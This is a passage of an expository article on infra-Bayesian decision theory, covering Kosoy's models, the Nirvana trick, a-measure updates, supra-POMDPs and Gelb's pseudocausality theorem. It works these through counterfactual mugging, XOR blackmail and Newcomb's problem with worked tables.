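In the same 2019 discussion, Kosoy said that learning with incomplete models doesn't work for counterfactual mugging. She wrote that Omega's dependence on a counterfactual world "is not in the space of models at all."

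At that time, an incomplete model was a set of ordinary environments, and the set didn't depend on the agent's policy. Let z be the probability that heads brings the prize. An agent that pays faces z = 1 and one that refuses faces z = 0, so a set that covers both agents must contain both values. Paying is worth 5,000z − 50 dollars a round, and refusing is worth 5,000z. The worst case for both is z = 0, where paying is worth −$50 and refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses.

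To justify paying, the model would have to exclude z = 0 for agents that pay and keep it for agents that refuse, which a fixed set of environments can't do. The termite-rate model constrains letters just as loosely, but this does no harm because a refuser's average loss is the same whichever rounds bring a letter. In the mugging, however, the model leaves the $10,000 open.

Kosoy didn't think that simply adding Omega's rule to the list of hypotheses would solve the problem. In her view, a type of model is meaningful only if some algorithm can learn models of that type, and she doubted that such an algorithm existed for Omega's rule. She thought incomplete models would be enough if the agent could commit in advance.

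Her negative claim is best read as denying that the agent is guaranteed to pay. An agent might still pay because it believes a false model, such as the Linked hypothesis described earlier. But that model's predictions hold only because the agent happens to pay every time, so a theorem about true hypotheses doesn't apply to it.

Kosoy was more optimistic about Newcomb's problem, even with a policy predictor. She thought an incomplete model could probably capture such a predictor, but that the model would be complicated and hard to learn.

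Demski asked about a predictor much slower than the agent. Kosoy answered that if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will come to take one box, because it can learn that the predictor will fill the box if it does so for long enough. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent will take both boxes. Demski worried about an agent that discounts the future so steeply that the extra $1,000 now outweighs the later gains. Kosoy thought that such an agent should take both boxes, since it does care more about the present round. Demski wasn't convinced that the agent's preferences were to blame, because the agent could still regret not being the kind that predictably takes one box.

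Kosoy called herself "genuinely unsure" about only one class of problems, superrationality, in which agents cooperate because they reason alike. She has since changed her position on counterfactual mugging. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), a model assigns a separate convex set of distributions to each decision. If the decisions are whole policies, a model can include the prize for an agent that pays Omega and leave it out for one that refuses.

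## How does infra-Bayesianism get an agent to pay the mugger?

Kosoy's incomplete models failed in the mugging because a fixed set of environments had to include one in which heads brings no prize, and paying in that environment only wastes $100. Infra-Bayesianism, which she and Appel set out in 2020, keeps the fixed set and the worst-case rule but adds a special reward for any action that contradicts the prediction. This reward makes paying the better plan before the toss. The agent also keeps a record of what it could expect from the outcomes that didn't occur, which makes it follow the plan and pay after tails.

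### Rewarding wrong predictions

An ordinary environment can't respond to what the agent would have done, but it can have a prediction written into it from the start. The mugging involves a single decision, so two environments cover every prediction that Omega could make:

- **Predicted to pay:** Heads brings $10,000. On tails Omega asks for $100, and the agent loses $100 if it pays.
- **Predicted to refuse:** Heads brings nothing. On tails Omega asks for $100, and the agent loses nothing if it refuses.

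Neither description covers an agent that does the opposite of what Omega predicted. The Nirvana trick covers this case by giving the best possible reward to any history in which the agent contradicts the prediction. In the theory's original version, this reward is infinite and the history ends there.

The infinite reward for a wrong prediction is there to change which environment counts as the worst case. The agent isn't expected to collect it, since Omega doesn't make mistakes. The agent judges each policy by the environment in which that policy does worst, and an environment that offers a chance of infinite reward is never the worst one. So although the set of environments is the same for every agent, the worst case for an agent that pays is the environment where Omega predicted payment, and the worst case for an agent that refuses is the one where Omega predicted refusal.

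Apart from Nirvana, these environments are two of the Bayesian learner's earlier hypotheses: Free, in which heads always brings the prize, and None, in which it never does. The Bayesian learner treated them as competing hypotheses, and its behaviour determined which of them its experience ruled out. The infra-Bayesian agent combines them in a single hypothesis without assigning either a probability.

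### The worst cases

The expected rewards in the mugging, before the coin lands, are:

| | Predicted to pay | Predicted to refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × ∞ = ∞ | $4,950 |
| Agent refuses | 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × ∞ = ∞ | $0 | $0 |

The agent pays. Without the trick, paying would be worth −$50 in the environment that predicted refusal, and refusing would have the better worst case, as it did in Kosoy's earlier analysis.

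In XOR blackmail, the prediction also determines when letters arrive. A letter arrives in the 90% of rounds without termites if the agent is predicted to pay, and in the 10% with termites if it is predicted to refuse.

| | Predicted to pay | Predicted to refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | −0.1 × 1,000,000 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −$100,900 | 0.1 × ∞ + 0.9 × 0 = ∞ | −$100,900 |
| Agent refuses | −0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × ∞ = ∞ | −0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 0 = −$100,000 | −$100,000 |

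The agent refuses to pay in XOR blackmail. In both XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, the worst case of each policy equals its true average per round, so the agent ranks the policies correctly. The same method works in Newcomb's problem, where the worst case is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

The full hypothesis also contains mixtures, such as an environment that predicts payment with probability 0.3 and refusal otherwise. These don't change the results, because a mixture that gives any probability to the wrong prediction has some chance of leading to Nirvana, so its expected reward is infinite.

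The trick works only if the special reward suits the decision rule. Suppose that contradicting the prediction brought an infinite loss instead. Under the worst-case rule, both policies would be worth minus infinity, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either. But an agent that judged policies by their best case would pay Omega, because it would value paying at $4,950 and refusing at $0. Getting the right answer in these problems is therefore no argument for the worst-case rule. The argument for that rule is still the guarantee it gives for credal sets in general.

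### Does the reward have to be infinite?

Learning theory usually assumes that rewards lie between fixed limits, so a second version of the trick replaces the infinite reward with the highest reward the problem allows.

In the mugging, that reward is $10,000. If Omega predicted refusal, an agent that pays expects 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,000 = $5,000. If Omega predicted payment, it expects $4,950, so the worst case is still the one where Omega predicted correctly. Refusing still has a worst case of $0, so the agent pays.

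A reward of $9,900 would be just enough. With a reward of $6,000, the worst case for paying would be a wrong prediction, worth only $3,000. The agent would still pay, because $3,000 is more than $0, but it would undervalue the game. It would refuse to take part for a fee of $4,000, although taking part is worth $4,950.

In XOR blackmail, the best possible reward is a loss of $0. An agent that refuses when the blackmailer predicted payment therefore loses 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 0 = $100,000 on average, and one that pays when the blackmailer predicted refusal loses nothing. The worst cases are again −$100,900 for paying and −$100,000 for refusing, but this time there is no margin, because an agent that refuses loses as much on average when the prediction is wrong as when it is correct.

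The finite reward is large enough here because the agent has a good chance of exposing a wrong prediction. In the mugging, the agent can contradict Omega whenever the coin lands tails. In the blackmail, an agent that refuses can expose a false prediction of payment in 90% of rounds, and one that pays can expose a false prediction of refusal in 10% of rounds. In other problems, such as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent may have no such chance.

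Both versions have problems with random policies. An agent that pays on a random 99% of tails has some chance of contradicting either prediction. With an infinite reward, its expected reward is infinite in both environments, so it prefers this policy to always paying.

With a reward of $10,000, the error is smaller. An agent that pays with probability p expects 10,000 − 5,050p dollars if Omega predicted payment and 5,000p dollars if Omega predicted refusal. The lower of these two values peaks at about $4,975, when p is about 0.995. This looks better than the $4,950 from always paying, but an agent that follows this policy averages about $4,925.

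The original theory therefore considers only deterministic policies. If the agent tosses a coin, the theory treats the coin as part of the environment. The agent deterministically chooses to toss it, and a hypothesis can specify whether the predictor foresees the result.

### What the agent keeps after an observation

These values apply before the round begins. Suppose the coin has landed tails and the agent conditions both environments on this in the ordinary way. If Omega predicted payment, paying now yields −$100 and refusing yields Nirvana. If Omega predicted refusal, paying yields Nirvana and refusing yields $0. The worst cases are −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent abandons its plan to pay.

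The Nirvana trick alone therefore doesn't get the agent to pay once it has seen tails. Infra-Bayesianism also replaces probability distributions with affine measures, or a-measures. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* defines an a-measure as a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a weight of at least 0, and b is an added constant, also at least 0. If f gives the reward for each history, the a-measure has the value

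λE_μ[f] + b.

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and the agent values a policy by the lowest value it has under any a-measure in the set. A credal set is the special case in which every a-measure has weight 1 and constant 0.

When the agent makes an observation, it changes each a-measure as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, and g gives the reward for each history. The first part keeps the probabilities of the remaining histories without rescaling them to sum to 1. The second part adds to the constant the expected reward from the histories the observation rules out.

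In the mugging, both environments start with a weight of 1 and a constant of 0. After tails:

- **Predicted to pay:** The weight falls to 0.5. The constant becomes 0.5 × 10,000 = $5,000, the reward that the agent expected from heads.
- **Predicted to refuse:** The weight falls to 0.5, and the constant stays at $0 because heads would have brought nothing.

If the agent pays, the environment that predicted payment is worth 5,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = $4,950, and the other environment leads to Nirvana. If the agent refuses, the environment that predicted refusal is worth 0 + 0.5 × 0 = $0, and the other environment leads to Nirvana. The worst case is still $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent pays.

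A last step rescales the a-measures so that a reward of 0 everywhere has the value 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere has the value 1. Here this doubles both the weights and the constants, giving $9,900 for paying and $0 for refusing. The ranking stays the same. (The theory first converts all rewards to a scale from 0 to 1, which keeps the constants from becoming negative. Using dollars doesn't affect any of the comparisons.)

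In the blackmail, a letter arrives with probability 0.9 if the blackmailer predicted payment and 0.1 if the blackmailer predicted refusal. When a letter arrives, these probabilities become the weights of the two environments. The constant for the predicted-payment environment is −$100,000, the expected loss from termites in rounds without a letter. The constant for the predicted-refusal environment is $0. Paying is worth −100,000 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −$100,900 in the worst case, and refusing is worth 0 − 0.1 × 1,000,000 = −$100,000, so the agent still refuses after receiving the letter.

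The next table shows the worst cases for paying and refusing if the agent keeps only part of this information, assuming contradictions earn infinite reward.

| What the agent keeps | Mugging after tails: pay / refuse | Blackmail with a letter: pay / refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Neither weight nor constant | −$100 / $0 | −$1,000 / −$1,000,000 |
| Weight only | −$50 / $0 | −$900 / −$100,000 |
| Constant only | $4,900 / $0 | −$101,000 / −$1,000,000 |
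| Weight and constant | $4,950 / $0 | −$100,900 / −$100,000 |

The constant is enough to make the agent pay Omega. In XOR blackmail, the agent also needs the weight. Without it, the agent treats the letter as equally likely under both predictions and overestimates the loss from refusing.

With a single probability distribution, the constant would add the same amount to the value of every action, so it wouldn't affect the agent's choice. The rescaling would remove it, leaving Bayes' rule. When there are several environments, their constants can differ, and the differences help determine which environment is worst for each action, so a prize on heads can affect a decision on tails.

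In a more complicated problem, the constant also depends on what the agent would have done after other observations, so the agent has to remember the rest of its plan. In the mugging and the blackmail, it makes only one decision in each round, so it doesn't have to do this.

The calculation is manageable in small problems. The update is linear, so it turns the corners of a set of a-measures into the corners of the new set, and the worst case always lies at a corner. A program therefore needs to store only the corners. For the mugging, these are the two a-measures above, although the full set also contains all their mixtures.

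The update rule was designed to make an agent's ranking of actions after an observation match its ranking of plans beforehand. Someone who thinks, like Schwarz, that the agent should ignore how the situation arose can reject this requirement, so the rule doesn't settle whether paying after tails is rational. A learner has a practical reason to accept the requirement, since regret compares whole policies from the start, and a learner that abandons a good plan halfway through each round will have high regret.

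### The earlier blackmail models, updated correctly

The new rule also fixes Kosoy's 2019 treatment of XOR blackmail, which didn't use Nirvana. With ordinary conditioning, her agent planned to refuse but could switch to paying once a letter arrived, because the model in which paying prevents termites then looked better than the one in which termites strike 10% of houses whatever the agent does.

Let x again be the probability of a letter when the house has termites. After a letter, refusing under the termite-rate model is worth

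−1,000,000 × 0.1x − 1,000,000 × 0.1(1 − x) = −$100,000.

The first term is the expected loss now that the letter has come, and the second is the constant for termites without a letter. Their sum is the same for every x. Paying instead costs up to $1,000 more, so its worst case is −$101,000. The agent calculated these same values before the letter came.

Under the prevention model, the worst case is still that a letter almost never comes and every house has termites. The constant keeps this case in the calculation after a letter arrives, because an environment in which letters are rare has a small weight and a constant close to −$1,000,000. Paying and refusing are therefore both worth −$1,000,000 under this model, so the agent has no reason to pay under it, however much more likely the model is than the termite-rate model.

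The agent also stops buying the $200,000 termite treatment that it had planned to decline. Under the termite-rate model, declining is still worth −$100,000 after a letter. Buying when a letter comes and declining otherwise could be worth as little as −$280,000, if letters come to exactly the houses without termites.

### Letting probability disappear

A newer version of the theory does not use a special reward. When an agent contradicts the prediction, the probability of that history disappears.

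This version uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so the worst case is the highest expected loss. A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its probabilities may add up to less than 1. The missing probability represents a logical contradiction, such as an agent refusing when a perfect predictor expected it to pay. It adds nothing to the expected loss, just like an outcome with a loss of 0.

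A supracontribution is a closed convex set of contributions that includes, along with any contribution θ, every contribution that gives no event more probability than θ does. These smaller contributions never raise the highest expected loss, so including them doesn't affect the agent's decisions.

A supra-POMDP is a POMDP in which the starting state and the transitions can be supracontributions. In a predictor problem, each state records the predicted policy and what the agent has observed so far in the round. For the mugging, the states and transitions are:

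1. The round starts in one of two states, "predicted to pay" or "predicted to refuse". The model gives no probability for either.
2. From both states, the coin leads to heads or tails with probability 0.5 each.
3. After heads, the agent gets $10,000 if the state says that it would pay and $0 if the state says that it would refuse. Its action makes no difference.
4. After tails, an action that matches the prediction has its usual result, −$100 for paying or $0 for refusing. An action that contradicts the prediction leads to no state at all, and that branch's probability of 0.5 disappears.
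5. After the result, the next round begins at step 1, and either prediction is possible again.

The blackmail has the same two starting states. From "predicted to pay", the agent gets a letter with probability 0.9 and loses $1,000 if it pays. With probability 0.1 it gets no letter and loses $1,000,000 to termites. From "predicted to refuse", the agent gets a letter with probability 0.1 and loses $1,000,000 if it refuses. With probability 0.9 it gets no letter and loses nothing. If the agent contradicts the prediction after a letter, the probability of that branch disappears.

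In the mugging, a reward of $10,000 becomes a loss of 0, −$100 becomes a loss of 1, and $0 becomes a loss of 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990. In the blackmail, the loss is the dollar amount divided by 1,000,000.

| | Expected loss if predicted to pay | Expected loss if predicted to refuse | Highest loss, converted to dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging: agent pays | 0.5 | 0.495 | $4,950 |
| Mugging: agent refuses | 0 | 0.990 | $0 |
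| Blackmail: agent pays | 0.1009 | 0 | −$100,900 |
| Blackmail: agent refuses | 0.1 | 0.1 | −$100,000 |

The agent chooses the policy whose highest loss is smaller, so it pays Omega and refuses the blackmailer. It would still refuse the blackmailer if the termite rate were 1% instead of 10%, because the highest loss would be 0.01099 for paying him and 0.01 for refusing.

The finite version of the Nirvana trick gives the same results. A loss of 0.495 in the mugging corresponds to a reward of $5,000, which the agent also expected from paying after a wrong prediction when Nirvana was worth $10,000. In general, a contribution whose probabilities add up to λ is equivalent to an a-measure with weight λ and a constant of (1 − λ) times the best reward. The missing probability has the same effect as the Nirvana reward, so Nirvana doesn't have to be added to the list of outcomes.

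The supra-POMDP also avoids the problem that ruled out ordinary POMDPs, which have to give a payer and a refuser with identical histories the same chance of a prize. It does not specify the starting state of each round, and the worst case for each agent begins in the state where the prediction about that agent is correct. The payer can therefore count on the prize in every round, while the refuser can't.

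### Is this evidential decision theory in disguise?

An evidential decision theorist who was certain that the predictor never errs would ignore every case in which the action contradicts the prediction. The Nirvana trick makes the agent ignore the same cases, so it might seem to be just a complicated way to write evidential decision theory.

In Newcomb's problem, the two are equivalent. Both compare $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking two. The agent observes nothing relevant before it chooses, so the update rule doesn't affect its decision.

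Evidential and infra-Bayesian agents differ once they have made an observation. After seeing tails or receiving a letter, an evidential agent compares the same figures as an agent that combines the Nirvana trick with ordinary conditioning, which keeps neither the weight nor the constant. Both of these agents therefore refuse Omega and pay the blackmailer. An agent that uses the infra-Bayesian update instead pays Omega and refuses the blackmailer.

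The two approaches can differ even before an observation. The policy-evidential calculation described earlier excluded only the cases that contradict a policy, averaged over the remaining payers and refusers, and slightly favoured refusing Omega.

An infra-Bayesian agent judges a policy by its worst case across environments, not by an average over them. If Omega predicted payment, paying has an expected value of $4,950. If Omega predicted refusal, the coin has a half chance of landing heads, which brings no prize, and a half chance of landing tails, where paying contradicts the prediction. The agent counts that contradiction as the best possible outcome, so this environment never lowers the value of paying.

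Taking the worst case is essential here. If the agent used a Nirvana reward of $10,000 but averaged over the two predictions with equal probability, paying would be worth (4,950 + 5,000)/2 = $4,975 and refusing would be worth (10,000 + 0)/2 = $5,000. The agent would refuse because it would treat the impossible reward for proving Omega wrong as a real possibility.

The objection is still partly right. An evidential agent also pays Omega and refuses the blackmailer if it treats its disposition as a separate variable, chooses a policy before the round and binds itself to that choice. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to bind itself, because its update preserves the plan, and it doesn't need to assign a probability to being a payer or a refuser. But it does need a hypothesis that connects the predictions to the rewards. In these two problems it makes the same choices as a functional decision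 theorist, who needs a graph of what depends on the decision procedure.

### What changed after 2019

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes", and her examples included Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. Less than two years earlier, she had said that counterfactual mugging was outside her space of models.

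Both statements make sense given the theory at the time. The 2019 models couldn't connect the prize to what the agent would do on tails. The Nirvana trick connects them through the rewards and leaves the environments ordinary. The update with weights and constants then meant that the agent no longer had to fix its whole policy at the start.

In 2019, Kosoy also doubted whether an agent could ever learn that Omega responds to its policy. The Nirvana trick doesn't resolve this doubt, because a real agent never reaches Nirvana and so learns nothing from it. The calculations in this section assume the agent already has the right hypothesis.

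The agent can give that hypothesis little weight and still pay. Suppose it gives the hypothesis a weight of w and gives the rest to None, the ordinary hypothesis that heads never brings a prize. Paying is then worth 4,950w − 50(1 − w) dollars and refusing is worth $0, so the agent pays if w is more than 1%. The update doesn't change which option is worth more, so the agent also pays after the coin has landed tails.

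## Which predictor problems does the infra-Bayesian method not solve?

Infra-Bayesianism can fail when the agent has no way to prove a wrong prediction wrong. Kosoy said on AXRP that it solves practically all the paradoxes, but elsewhere she gives this as the main exception. The Nirvana reward, or the disappearing probability that later replaced it, matters only if the agent reaches a situation where it does something the predictor didn't expect. If Omega can make a mistake the agent never gets a chance to expose, that mistake may be the worst case, and the agent may undervalue its best policy.

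### Pseudocausal problems

A predictor problem is pseudocausal if the agent always has some chance of exposing a harmful wrong prediction. Gelb's essay *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives an exact definition. Let S(π) be the set of histories that can occur in one round when the agent follows policy π and Omega predicts this correctly. Let C(π\*) be the set of histories in which every action is one that π\* would also have taken. The problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π\* such that, for every policy π,

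if S(π) lies within C(π\*), then π is optimal too.

In other words, no inferior policy differs from π\* only in situations that an agent following the inferior policy never meets.

In the mugging, π\* is to pay, and a refuser sometimes keeps its $100 on tails, which a payer would never do. In the blackmail, π\* is to refuse, and a payer sometimes pays after receiving a letter, which a refuser would never do. Both problems are therefore pseudocausal. A payer that Omega mistakes for a refuser exposes the error in half of all rounds. A refuser that the blackmailer mistakes for a payer exposes the error in every round without termites, which is 90% of rounds at a termite rate of 10% and 99% at the 1% rate in Gelb's version.

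The method can fail here only by undervaluing the best policy. It values each policy by its worst case, and a correct prediction is always among the possibilities it considers, so it never overvalues a policy.

Kosoy calls pseudocausality a fairness condition. She considers it weaker than the condition causal decision theory needs and slightly stronger than the one for functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair even if the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Pseudocausality allows this dependence only if a wrong prediction would sometimes bring about that situation.

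### Transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees whether box B holds $1,000,000 before it chooses. Gelb distinguishes two rules that a perfect Omega might follow.

Under the first rule, Omega leaves box B empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B empty. The best policy is to take only B when it is empty and both boxes when it is full. An agent with this policy always finds B full and collects $1,001,000. If Omega wrongly predicted that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B empty, the agent would find B empty and take only B, making the prediction false. The problem is pseudocausal, and the infra-Bayesian agent chooses the best policy.

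Under the second rule, Omega fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only B on seeing it full. An agent that would do so gets $1,000,000 if Omega predicts correctly. But if Omega wrongly expects this agent to take both boxes, it leaves B empty, so the agent never sees B full and can't show that it would have taken only B.

The following table assumes that the agent takes both boxes whenever B is empty, since taking only B would then bring nothing.

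| Agent's choice when B is full | Omega expects only B | Omega expects both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only B | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes both | Contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The two policies have the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that earns $1,000,000 from an accurate Omega. If it gives even a little weight to an ordinary hypothesis in which B is sometimes full regardless of the agent's policy, it will favour taking both boxes, because doing so earns an extra $1,000 under that hypothesis.

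A larger Nirvana reward doesn't help, because even an infinite reward has no effect on an agent that has no chance of reaching it. Experience doesn't help either if this supra-POMDP is the agent's only hypothesis, because it leaves Omega's prediction open at the start of every round. An agent that has found box B full a thousand times still has to allow for it being empty in the next round.

Functional decision theory recommends taking only B when it is full. Gelb describes the infra-Bayesian method as an approximation to that theory, and she considers it an advantage that a learning agent can run the method as code. The approximation fails in only one of her examples, the second transparent rule.

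### How much does a small chance of exposure help?

Gelb then makes Omega slightly unreliable. Under the modified second rule, when Omega expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing B full, it still fills B with probability ε. An agent that Omega has misjudged now occasionally sees B full and can show that the prediction was wrong, so the problem becomes pseudocausal.

Whether a small ε is enough depends on the Nirvana reward and the number of rounds. Suppose ε is 1% and Omega expects the agent to take both boxes. In a single round, an agent that would take only B has a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of contradicting Omega. If the Nirvana reward for that contradiction equals the highest payoff in the problem, $1,001,000, the agent averages $11,000. An agent that would take both boxes also averages $11,000, because it has a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of actually collecting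 $1,001,000. The two agents still tie, as they would for any ε below 0.999.

Any Nirvana reward above $1,001,000, including an infinite one, would break the tie for any positive ε. In a single round, however, the agent would still value taking only B at less than the full $1,000,000 unless the reward were at least about $99.9 million.

Repetition makes such a large reward unnecessary. In the supra-POMDP, a contradiction removes the probability of the entire history, including all later rounds. If Omega misjudges the agent in every round, only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the probability remains after n rounds. The losses from wrong predictions therefore carry less and less weight, so the worst case can't depend on them for long.

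With ε = 1%, Gelb's model gives the following guaranteed averages per round:

| Number of rounds | Takes only B when full | Takes both when full |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 2 | $20,900 | $11,000 |
| 100 | about $635,000 | $11,000 |
| 1,000 | about $964,000 | $11,000 |
| 10,000 | about $997,000 | $11,000 |

Taking only B is already better with two rounds, and its guarantee approaches the true value of $1,000,000 as the number of rounds grows. Any positive ε eventually has this effect, but a smaller ε takes more rounds. The guarantee comes within $10,000 of the true value after roughly 3,400 rounds if ε is 1%, and after roughly 35 million if ε is one in a million.

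An agent that discounts the future can't wait that long. With γ = 0.99 and ε at one in a million, it values taking only B at about $2,000 a round and taking both at about $1,000. This ranking is correct, but the difference is so small that another hypothesis could easily reverse the ranking. For example, under a hypothesis in which B is full half the time regardless of the agent's policy, taking both earns $500 a round more than taking only B. An agent that considers both hypotheses will take B alone if the hypothesis about Omega has more than about a third of their combined weight.

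### Gelb's theorem

Gelb gives a general condition under which planning with the supra-POMDP leads to the right policy. As before, losses lie between 0 and 1. Let L\* be the lowest average loss per round that any policy can achieve against the real predictor. Her theorem assumes that the problem is pseudocausal, that each round has the same fixed length, that there are finitely many observations and actions, and that the agent's policy is deterministic. The predictor in each round responds only to the policy for that round. As γ approaches 1, two things then hold:

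- The lowest worst-case loss in the supra-POMDP approaches L\*.
- If an agent's worst-case loss approaches that minimum, its true loss approaches L\* as well.

The proof first notes that the worst case is taken over a set of predictions that always includes the correct one, so a policy's worst-case loss is never lower than its true loss. It follows that no policy can have a worst-case loss below L\*.

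We still need to show that some policy comes close to L\*. Suppose the agent follows π\* in every round. If a prediction leads to a loss above L\* in some round, the prediction must be wrong, and because the problem is pseudocausal, the agent has some chance of exposing it. The argument involves only finitely many predictions, so for some number c below 1, each such round leaves at most a fraction c of the remaining probability. After m of these rounds, at most cᵐ remains, and the total loss can't exceed that amount.

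The costly rounds also take up a limited share of the discounted total. Even if they all come first, the loss is at most (1 − γᵐ) + γᵐL\*. The first bound is close to zero when m is large, and the second is close to L\* when m is small, provided γ is close enough to 1. So even in the worst case, no value of m keeps the loss far above L\*.

The theorem's second conclusion follows because the true loss can't exceed the worst-case loss.

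Counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail don't need the limit. The calculations in the last section show that when the agent follows the best policy in either problem, a wrong prediction never leads to a greater loss than a correct one. The worst-case loss therefore equals the true loss in a single round, whatever the value of γ. The noisy transparent problem needs the limit, with c = 1 − ε.

The first conclusion fails whenever a problem isn't pseudocausal. Whichever optimal policy the agent follows, Omega could mistake it in every round for an agent following some inferior policy, and the agent's actions would never reveal the mistake. The agent's worst-case loss would stay above L\* no matter how long it played.

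Gelb gives five examples besides the noisy one, counting the two transparent rules separately. The table shows the mistake that matters most in each and how likely an agent following the best policy is to expose it.

| Problem | Best policy | Omega's mistaken prediction | Chance of exposure per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take only B | Takes both | 100% |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pays | 99% with Gelb's termite rate of 1% (90% with a rate of 10%) |
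| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Refuses | 50% |
| Transparent, first rule | Take only B if empty, both if full | Takes both if empty | 100% |
| Transparent, second rule | Take only B if full | Takes both whether B is empty or full | 0% |
| Transparent, second rule with noise | Take only B if full | Takes both whether B is empty or full | ε |

All of the predictor problems meet the condition except the second transparent rule without noise. The theorem covers planning by an agent that already has the right hypothesis, so a learner with several hypotheses also needs a regret guarantee.

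### Predictors that respond to probabilities

A single action can contradict a prediction about a deterministic policy, but rarely a prediction about probabilities. Suppose that in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, Omega fills box B only if it estimates at least a 0.9 probability that the agent will take only box B, and it wrongly estimates 0.8. An agent that always takes only B never does anything Omega considered impossible. Even twenty such choices in a row would have a probability of about 1% under Omega's estimate, so no history disappears from the model.

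In the worst case for this agent, Omega keeps underestimating it and leaves B empty in every round. Taking both boxes guarantees the agent $1,000, whereas taking only B could leave it with nothing, so it takes both.

The original theory can avoid this problem because it treats the decision to toss a coin as the agent's action. If Omega predicts which coin the agent will choose, the agent can show that the prediction is wrong by choosing a different one. The agent still needs a hypothesis in which its reward depends on the coin's bias and not on how the coin lands, and Kosoy worries that it would struggle to discover this from experience.

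If Omega fills B with the same probability with which the agent takes only B, the agent has to change that probability and hold the new value for a while to notice the connection. If it switches from 90% to 80%, it needs about a hundred rounds at each setting before the difference in how often B is full reaches twice its standard error. A switch from 90% to 89% requires about 7,500 rounds at each setting.

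Kosoy has suggested that a newer theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, could deal with some of these predictors. On AXRP, she described a programme for applying infra-Bayesianism to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. In the physicalist theory, a hypothesis describes both the universe from outside and the mathematical facts about what programs do, including the agent's own program.

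In Kosoy's sketch of how physicalist agents would learn, small differences in probability have small effects on how the agent values a policy. The agent computes a policy's loss by adding each policy's expected loss to its distance from the policy being evaluated, then taking the smallest total. Kosoy suspects, but has not proved, that with enough rounds these agents would behave as functional decision theory recommends, provided that Omega's response is Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the agent's probabilities changes Omega's behaviour by at most a fixed multiple of that change. This condition excludes an Omega that rewards a probability of exactly 1 and gives nothing for 0.999999.

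### When the coin is a mathematical fact

Omega can also replace the physical coin with a mathematical fact that the agent hasn't worked out, such as whether the billionth digit of π is even. Decision theorists call this a logical coin. If Omega uses a new digit in each round, and about half the digits count as heads, an agent that can't calculate them in time faces practically the same problem as before.

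The problem changes if Omega uses the same digit in every round. Over a thousand rounds, an agent that always pays on tails either gains $10,000,000 or loses $100,000. If it initially considers heads and tails equally likely, paying still has an expected value of $4,950 a round. But once it has seen tails, it can infer that every later round will be tails.

An infra-Bayesian agent's behavior then depends on how it represents its ignorance. Suppose its only hypothesis is that a fair coin settles the digit once, before the first round. Its update retains the value of the prizes it would have won on heads, so it keeps paying after any number of tails.

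Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses: every round is heads, or every round is tails. Under the heads hypothesis, Omega never asks for money, so the agent can't expose the error if Omega wrongly expects it to refuse, just as it can't when box B stays empty. The worst case for an agent that pays is therefore $0 under the heads hypothesis and −$100 under the tails hypothesis, which averages −$50. Refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses.

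A learner would normally use separate hypotheses, since it expects to find out which one is true. Kosoy's physicalist agents learn about mathematics in a similar way, by running computations. She says that they won't endorse paying if Omega reuses the same logical coin indefinitely. They will endorse it if Omega uses a new coin every time, or switches to a new one after a fixed number of rounds. (In her setting, the rounds are stages of the agent's computation, and the agent learns from them before it acts in the outside world.)

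Kosoy thinks this arguably resolves a conflict that Demski noticed. An agent that always chooses by its initial beliefs does well in the mugging but makes no use of what it learns about mathematics. An agent that acts on what it learns gives up prizes that depended on its earlier ignorance. Under Kosoy's answer, the agent can learn any fact that stays the same and still pay when the facts keep changing. She leaves it to further research to determine exactly when such an agent pays.

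Refusing to pay when Omega reuses the same logical coin may not be a mistake. Paying is better on average over the answers the agent initially considered possible, but if the true answer is tails, the agent does better by refusing. No policy can do well by both standards, because if an agent would stop paying once it had learned that the answer was tails, Omega would stop awarding it prizes at the same point if the answer were heads.

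### Attempts to relax the condition

Acausal hypotheses can handle the second transparent rule. An acausal hypothesis can assign different outcomes to any two policies, even if they differ only in situations that never arise. Omega's prediction then matches the agent's actual policy from the start, so the worst case can't include a wrong prediction. An agent with the right acausal hypothesis would take only B when it is full. But the agent's whole policy now has to determine the starting state, so a supra-POMDP that responds only to the agent's actions is no longer enough. Pseudocausal problems are probably more tractable, though nobody has settled how much harder acausal hypotheses are to learn.

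Another approach is to make Nirvana worth more compared with ordinary rewards. Suppose Nirvana is worth 1 and all other rewards lie between 0 and x. Translating an acausal hypothesis into a pseudocausal one leaves the value of every policy unchanged if

chance of exposing a wrong prediction ≥ x × change in the probabilities of outcomes caused by the mistake.

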